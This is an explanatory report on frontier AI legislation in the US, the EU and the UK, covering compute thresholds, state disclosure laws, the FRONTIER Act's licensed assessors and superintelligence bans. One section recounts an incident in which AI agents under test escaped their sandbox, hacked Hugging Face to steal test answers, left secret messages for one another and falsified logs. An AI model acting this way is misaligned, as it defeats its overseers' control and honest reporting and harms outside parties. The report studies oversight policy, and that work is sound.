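# Frontier AI legislation in the United States and other G7 countries: bills that regulate or prohibit the most advanced systems

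## What is a frontier AI bill, and which ones are before legislatures?

Frontier AI legislation targets the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It places duties on developers based on how powerful their models are, regardless of how customers later use them. Most AI law instead regulates particular uses. A typical example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the only enacted federal statute in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) as of August. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them, but it imposes no duties on a company preparing to train a new model.

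France, Germany and Italy were the first G7 countries to come under frontier AI rules, through the EU AI Act of 2024. California and New York enacted their own rules in 2025. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced at least five frontier AI bills, but Congress had passed none of them. Proposals to ban superintelligent AI reached both Congress and the UK Parliament in September 2026.

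### Frontier models, training compute and superintelligence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Legislators cannot just list the models they want to cover, because that limit keeps moving, and capability is hard to measure in a way that a court could apply. US laws and bills mostly rely instead on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

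Training is a very long run of small corrections. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the training software compares the prediction with what actually came next, and then it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Every correction takes arithmetic, and the sum over the whole run is the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

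training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model that uses all of its one trillion parameters on each of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. FLOP is a total count of operations and is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measure a computer's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of state and international rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, confuses the two.

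Compute is an imperfect stand-in for a model's ability, because a better training method can produce the same ability with a smaller run. The sponsors of the federal bills seem to know this, because three of the bills provide for changing the compute threshold later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan House bill, a Commerce Department official could update the coverage thresholds, according to Steptoe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar starts at 10^25 operations in its House version, and a new secretary for AI would adjust the figure every year, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act starts at 10^26 operations. Changing its definition would be slower, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary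 service, because the Secretary of Energy would write a new rule and Congress would have to approve it.

Several of these texts also place heavier duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a frontier model and exceed a revenue threshold. A small laboratory with an equally powerful model has lighter duties. These duties are usually meant to prevent "catastrophic risk", which in US state bills means more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS. The definition excludes cases such as a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice, however serious the result.

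Superintelligence is harder to define. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word ordinarily means a theoretical AI that would surpass artificial general intelligence, itself a theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. Politicians use it more loosely. The week Sanders and Casar published their bill, President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

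A ban needs a tighter definition, and Sanders and Casar changed theirs within weeks. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined artificial superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only equalled people at many tasks would have met the first definition but might not meet the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A system that excelled only at cyberwarfare could in principle qualify on that basis.

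Because nobody is certain where superintelligence begins, the bill also restricts precursors, which are capabilities, resources or lines of research that may lead to it. Roll Call's examples are a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), includes the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down in the definition of superintelligence, though both look much more like precursors. The distinction matters because current models are far more likely to show a precursor than to surpass people at most things.

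### Four designs

The lightest design requires developers to write down how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, publish the document (a frontier AI framework), and report serious incidents to a public authority. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act work this way. CSIS compared nine policy frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice for the most capable models and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication at least in redacted form, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce them. The overlap is partly explained by a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading AI companies had already promised much of this, so the states largely made a voluntary practice mandatory.

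California's earlier S.B. 1047 was more demanding. It required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it placed obligations on auditors and the firms that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has the shutdown requirement.

The weakness of published plans is that the company sets its own standard and then judges whether it has met it. In an independent audit, an outsider makes that judgment, but how much this adds depends on what the outsider may examine. A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. An assessor of the risk itself must judge whether the promised measures are enough. The FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of check, with an annual compliance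 audit for large developers and, for the very largest, continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government.

State legislators have differed on whether to require outside audits. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed did not. California legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, so developers must only disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in S.B. 315, which makes that bill the most demanding of the state texts that CSIS describes as approved.

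Under pre-release review, the government examines a model before the public can use it. The clearest federal example is Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation program for advanced AI and require developers to take part before they could deploy. The main dispute is whether review should be compulsory, because a voluntary form already exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government. CSIS traces the administration's new interest to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted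 the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. But under a voluntary process, a company can decline to take part, or can release a model despite the examiners' concerns.

The last design is prohibition, which forbids a class of system altogether, so no safety plan or test result can make it legal. The Sanders-Casar bill and the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill take this approach. Because a prohibition has to describe its target before anyone has built it, definitions and precursors matter a great deal in these bills.

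Actual bills combine these designs. Sanders and Casar pair their permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI development, after which developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Two narrower House bills each focus on one requirement. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report certain events to the Commerce Department, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require them to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down.

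### What it takes for a bill to bind anyone

A US bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override a veto, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 at no fewer than 259 representatives and 56 senators, so an override would still need many Republican votes. Most bills never reach a vote because the committee that receives them does not act. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

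Each US state can pass its own AI laws without waiting for Congress, though a federal law can override them (preemption). In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, and California and New York went ahead with their own legislation.

In the United Kingdom, ministers introduce most bills that become law. A member of Parliament or a peer outside the government can introduce a private member's bill, but the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and without its support such a bill usually runs out of time. Members and peers can still use these bills to draw attention to an issue and press ministers to state a position. In the European Union, a regulation applies directly in every member state once the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council have adopted it, so national parliaments don't need to pass their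 own versions. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies in France, Germany and Italy, as well as foreign companies that put models on the EU market.

### Where the main texts stand

Press accounts often misdate these bills because sponsors tend to announce a bill, publish its text and formally introduce it on different days, and each step makes news. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with the bill number left blank. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, on 23 July, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and LegiScan's bill-tracking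 page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring date the introduction to June, presumably because of the draft.

The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar history. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors unveiled the text on 23 September. According to The Standard, Sanders introduced the Senate bill that day and Casar introduced the House bill the next day.

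| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Sponsor or origin | Main design | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union, including France, Germany and Italy | European Commission proposal | Risk-tier regulation by use; safety plans and incident reports for the most capable models | Law since 2024 |
| S.B. 53 | California | State Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Law since September 2025 |
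| RAISE Act | New York | Assemblymember Alex Bores (D), State Sen. Andrew Gounardes (D) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Law since December 2025 |
| S.B. 315 | Illinois | State Senate bill | Published safety plans with compulsory independent audits | Approved by June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R), Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Independent audits, with an emergency power to suspend | In two House committees since 23 July 2026 |
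| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | United States | Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R) | Incident reports | Before the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | United States | Rep. Ted Lieu (D), Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R) | Shutdown capability and incident reports | Before the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | United States | Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | Government review before release | In Senate committee; introduced 29 September 2025 |
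| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | United States | Sen. Bernie Sanders (I), Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Prohibition, with a pause and review before release | In Senate and House committees since September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | United Kingdom | Private member's bill | Prohibition | Before Parliament since September 2026 |

Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. Other proposals were not yet bills. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, was reportedly planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would bar models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that designs more capable AI) until federal safeguards exist. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan had published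 a framework that would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in the House in November and has proposed federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

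## What do California and New York already require?

California's S.B. 53 has applied to developers since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was law in early December 2026 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Both rely on disclosure, and neither requires a model to pass a safety test before the public can use it.

### What S.B. 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Its central duty applies only to large frontier developers, which must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final text, *SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include the capability level at which the company would treat a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would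 then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run the model.

Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they have to describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

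According to the committee, the law prescribes no particular standards for the framework and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that wrote that it rarely uses outside assessors would apparently still comply. Once a large developer has published its framework, however, breaking it violates the law, and the Attorney General can sue. Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

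The second duty, publishing a transparency report, applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold. They must publish the report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller company's report is a basic description, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Many companies already publish a "system card" with each major model, which counts as the report if it contains the required information.

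Transparency reports only cover models that a company releases, but a company may use its most capable models internally before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of these internally used models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The third duty is to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

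A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymized annual summary, which the office must start producing by 1 January 2027.

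Finally, S.B. 53 protects some whistleblowers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated team who notices something alarming may not qualify. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior that the company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

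Contractors do not qualify either, although some summaries of the law, including the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, say they do. The committee lists their removal among the final amendments. A state panel recommended adding them in November 2026, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered them.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. New York governors often settle disagreements this way. Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The final version takes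 effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The amended act copies much of S.B. 53, including its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of framework topics, but sets a different deadline for incident reports. Developers in New York will have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they cannot wait for an internal investigation to finish. The reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's banks and insurers.

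The department's power to make rules could matter more than the shorter deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office within the department holds this power. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements without a new statute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions of the models and developers covered, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

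New York also has something close to a registration system. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the program's costs. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. It exempts universities' academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which does little to exclude companies with nationwide chatbots.

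Illinois became the third state with a frontier law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315. The law combines New York's 72-hour deadline with whistleblower protection like California's, and adds an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must, from 2028, hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor evaluates whether the company substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report.

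Sources disagree on when the Illinois law's whistleblower duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York already requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. That seems to be a mistake, since Gluck's comparison of the New York and California laws lists no such duty.

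| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Some in January 2027, most in January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Ordinary reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
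| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees in safety roles | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

### What legislators removed

All three laws are milder than the bill that started the debate, Senator Scott Wiener's S.B. 1047. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely before the first training run. It also required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

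After vetoing the bill, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for S.B. 53. Legislators then deleted the new bill's requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also deleted provisions that would have given the Attorney General power to adjust which developers the law covers and required companies to disclose testing information. Another change let companies withhold their assessments of internal use from the public.

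According to the committee, the amendments narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm, so developers no longer had to report near misses in those categories to the state. This cut attracted less attention than the others, though it later mattered most.

In New York, the legislature's version of the RAISE Act prohibited companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The chapter amendment deleted that prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, but it also added duties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the earlier text did not require transparency reports or disclosure statements, and that its required safety protocol was less detailed than the framework that replaced it.

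### Why start with disclosure?

Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical rules. In his veto message, Newsom called for regulation based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and companies hold much of that evidence. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, make a similar case for incident reports. They argue that companies know far more about the risks than governments do, that experts have not settled on best practice, and that real incidents can help resolve disagreements that theoretical argument cannot.

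The shortage of agreed standards is also an argument against compulsory audits. During the Illinois debate, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the audit requirement would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. Financial auditors can work from detailed accounting rules, but no equally settled rules exist for deciding whether a company has done enough to stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

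Publication can also put pressure on companies without any official judging them. When one developer commits to a safeguard, competitors find it harder to argue that it is impractical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to compare frameworks in public.

The main objection is still that companies write their own standards. S.B. 53 can make this worse, because it penalizes a developer for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one. A company's lawyer would presumably prefer "we may consider pausing deployment" to "we will pause deployment if the model passes this test". Even a clear promise might be hard to enforce because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is still legally uncertain what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

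Newsom has since moved toward the critics' view. In November 2026 he released an expert panel's recommendations that the state set baseline standards and that independent organizations test and verify companies' work, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### How good are the published frameworks?

Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI assessed them in 2025. Most of the frameworks grew out of promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Companies have since adapted to the state laws. On the day the Illinois House passed S.B. 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

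The SaferAI researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who is responsible for the decisions. For every score, the researchers recorded the relevant quotation and their reasoning so that others could check it.

Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice in the group on each criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by borrowing from their competitors.

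Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many companies' self-written standards used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified in advance. The standards often qualified important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "as appropriate". Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. S.B. 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes, which should at least make such weakening easier to notice.

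These scores measure documents, not how carefully a company works. A developer might do far more than it promises, or less. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective, and the benchmark is demanding for a young industry, because aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods. The study was also done before S.B. 53 took effect, so some frameworks may have improved since. Most importantly, a company with a score of 8% could be in full compliance, because the law sets no minimum quality.

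### The Hugging Face incident and enforcement

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI showed how little California's reporting duty covers. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet. AI agents using the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

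S.B. 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the state. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why the duty might not apply. No one was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, which ruled out the three categories that require harm. The deception category was harder to rule out, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill and the escape arguably fell outside what the test was meant to provoke. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and it was even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially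 increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident, which strengthened the argument that deception was involved. The agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The official had given his view before the investigation was published. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be difficult to meet, and a regulator would probably need the missing report to judge whether it was met.

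New York's shorter deadline would not have solved the problem, because all three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Officials might not have learned much from a report either, since California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena propose extending the reporting duty to loss of control and stolen models, even when nobody is harmed, and giving agencies the power to investigate further.

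Wiener told Mission Local that S.B. 1047 would have covered the incident. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna did not regret opposing that bill, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level. S.B. 1047 never took effect, so it is hard to know how regulators would have applied it. The narrower criticism of S.B. 53 is easier to defend because legislators deliberately limited some incident categories to actual harm, and the state's first major loss-of-control case then fell outside the law.

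California Attorney General Rob Bonta has nevertheless sued OpenAI. He opened an investigation, served a subpoena around the start of October and filed the suit in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

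The complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not S.B. 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies, and S.B. 53 was meant to catch similar violations of published frameworks. But the case does not yet show that S.B. 53 can be enforced, because the state is relying mainly on much older and broader laws.

The state has started to restore some of what it removed. In September, Newsom signed S.B. 813, which creates a system of independent verification organizations to assess AI models, and A.B. 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. The November panel recommended making independent testing compulsory. It also recommended cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, covering more kinds of incident and protecting contractors and former employees who blow the whistle, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill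 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI, which opposed S.B. 1047, now wants S.B. 53 strengthened too. From 7 December 2026, state legislators could introduce bills based on the recommendations.

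## How would the FRONTIER Act oversee the largest developers?

The FRONTIER Act would require disclosures like those in California and New York law. An outside assessor with a federal license would also decide whether each of the largest developers is doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. But developers would not need the assessor's approval to release a model.

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft was 269 pages long and might have had to pass through eight House committees. The sponsors therefore moved most of it into 11 narrower bills and put the safety rules in a separate bill, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

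The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in the draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The bill also omits the draft's whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report violations.

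### Duties at each tier

The bill, which LegiScan lists as H.R. 9925, sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. Large and very large frontier developers also exceed set levels of revenue and AI spending. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report, often called a model card, with each new or substantially modified frontier model, much as in California. A company that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later.

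Frontier developers would also report critical safety incidents to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have 72 hours in most cases and 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, the same deadlines as New York's.

The bill defines these incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report July's Hugging Face breach, which a state official said California's law did not cover. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could still argue that agents escaping from a test don't qualify.

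The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year, whereas California lets companies decide how demanding theirs should be. An outside auditor would check every year whether each company had substantially complied with its framework. Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

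The bill's list of framework topics includes protecting model weights from theft but not containing models during tests. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, wanted to add containment language after the Hugging Face incident.

Very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment.

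### How an assessment would work

An organization that wants to become an IVO first sends the Under Secretary a plan covering the tests and measurements it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would follow up on problems, and who would do the work. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

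Licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, but the bill sets no date for the first license. Companies that are already very large then have up to a year from that license to hire an IVO. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days, the first compulsory assessment could come more than 18 months after enactment. If no suitable organization applied for a license, the duty to hire an IVO would never start.

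The developer hires a licensed IVO and must let it see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The bill requires only "timely access upon request" to what is reasonably necessary, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes this as access "at any time". The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. If the rules seriously limit the IVO's work, the IVO must describe the limits in its report.

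An IVO would also assess risks from models that a company uses only internally, so it could examine a powerful model months before the public had heard of it. The IVO might still miss a problem that the company concealed, and the bill would not protect an employee who told the IVO about the concealment.

The IVO then judges whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

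The IVO reports its findings and recommends corrections at least every six months. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back an unfavorable report. If new information invalidates a favorable finding, the IVO must send a supplemental report on a faster schedule.

| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer | At least every 6 months | Within 7 days of finding the problem |
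| Developer tells the IVO what it will fix | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO gives an opinion on the fixes | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer responds to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | Within 30 days of receiving the report | No such duty |

Suppose an IVO finds that a new model can help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, and that users can easily get around the safeguards. The IVO could recommend better safeguards, and the developer would have to describe its response. But the bill does not generally require developers to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create such a requirement, though the phrase could refer to correcting the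 IVO instead.

If the IVO decides that the inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order restricting the model. The 72 hours begin when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so a slow investigation would not violate the deadline.

The bill does not make clear how urgent a risk must be to count as imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or huge damage. On a literal reading, such a risk is "present" if it exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. An IVO that wanted to keep its client would presumably prefer a narrower reading.

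### Can an assessor paid by the developer be independent?

The bill requires developers to retain an IVO without specifying how it is paid, so the developer would presumably pay. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. A strict agency risked losing business to a more lenient one. The FRONTIER Act similarly does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a lenient one.

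An IVO would also have very few possible clients, so losing one could seriously harm it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which reviews a similar proposal by OpenAI, counts about five relevant laboratories.

The bill tries to deal with conflicts of interest. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for industry ties. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of any IVO that lost its independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent.

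The bill has firmer conflict-of-interest rules for the annual compliance auditor than for IVOs, even though the auditor's job leaves less room for judgment. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The section on IVOs contains neither rule, although the Under Secretary could add both by regulation.

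Supporters expect the licensing system to keep assessors honest. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues for a competitive market in which the government can revoke a license when an assessor's work fails in practice. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its license, and with it its business, if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

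This threat works only if the government notices bad work. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could go for years without an obvious failure. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, but would need staff who understood the technical work well enough to know when to order them. The courts would add little pressure, because IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.

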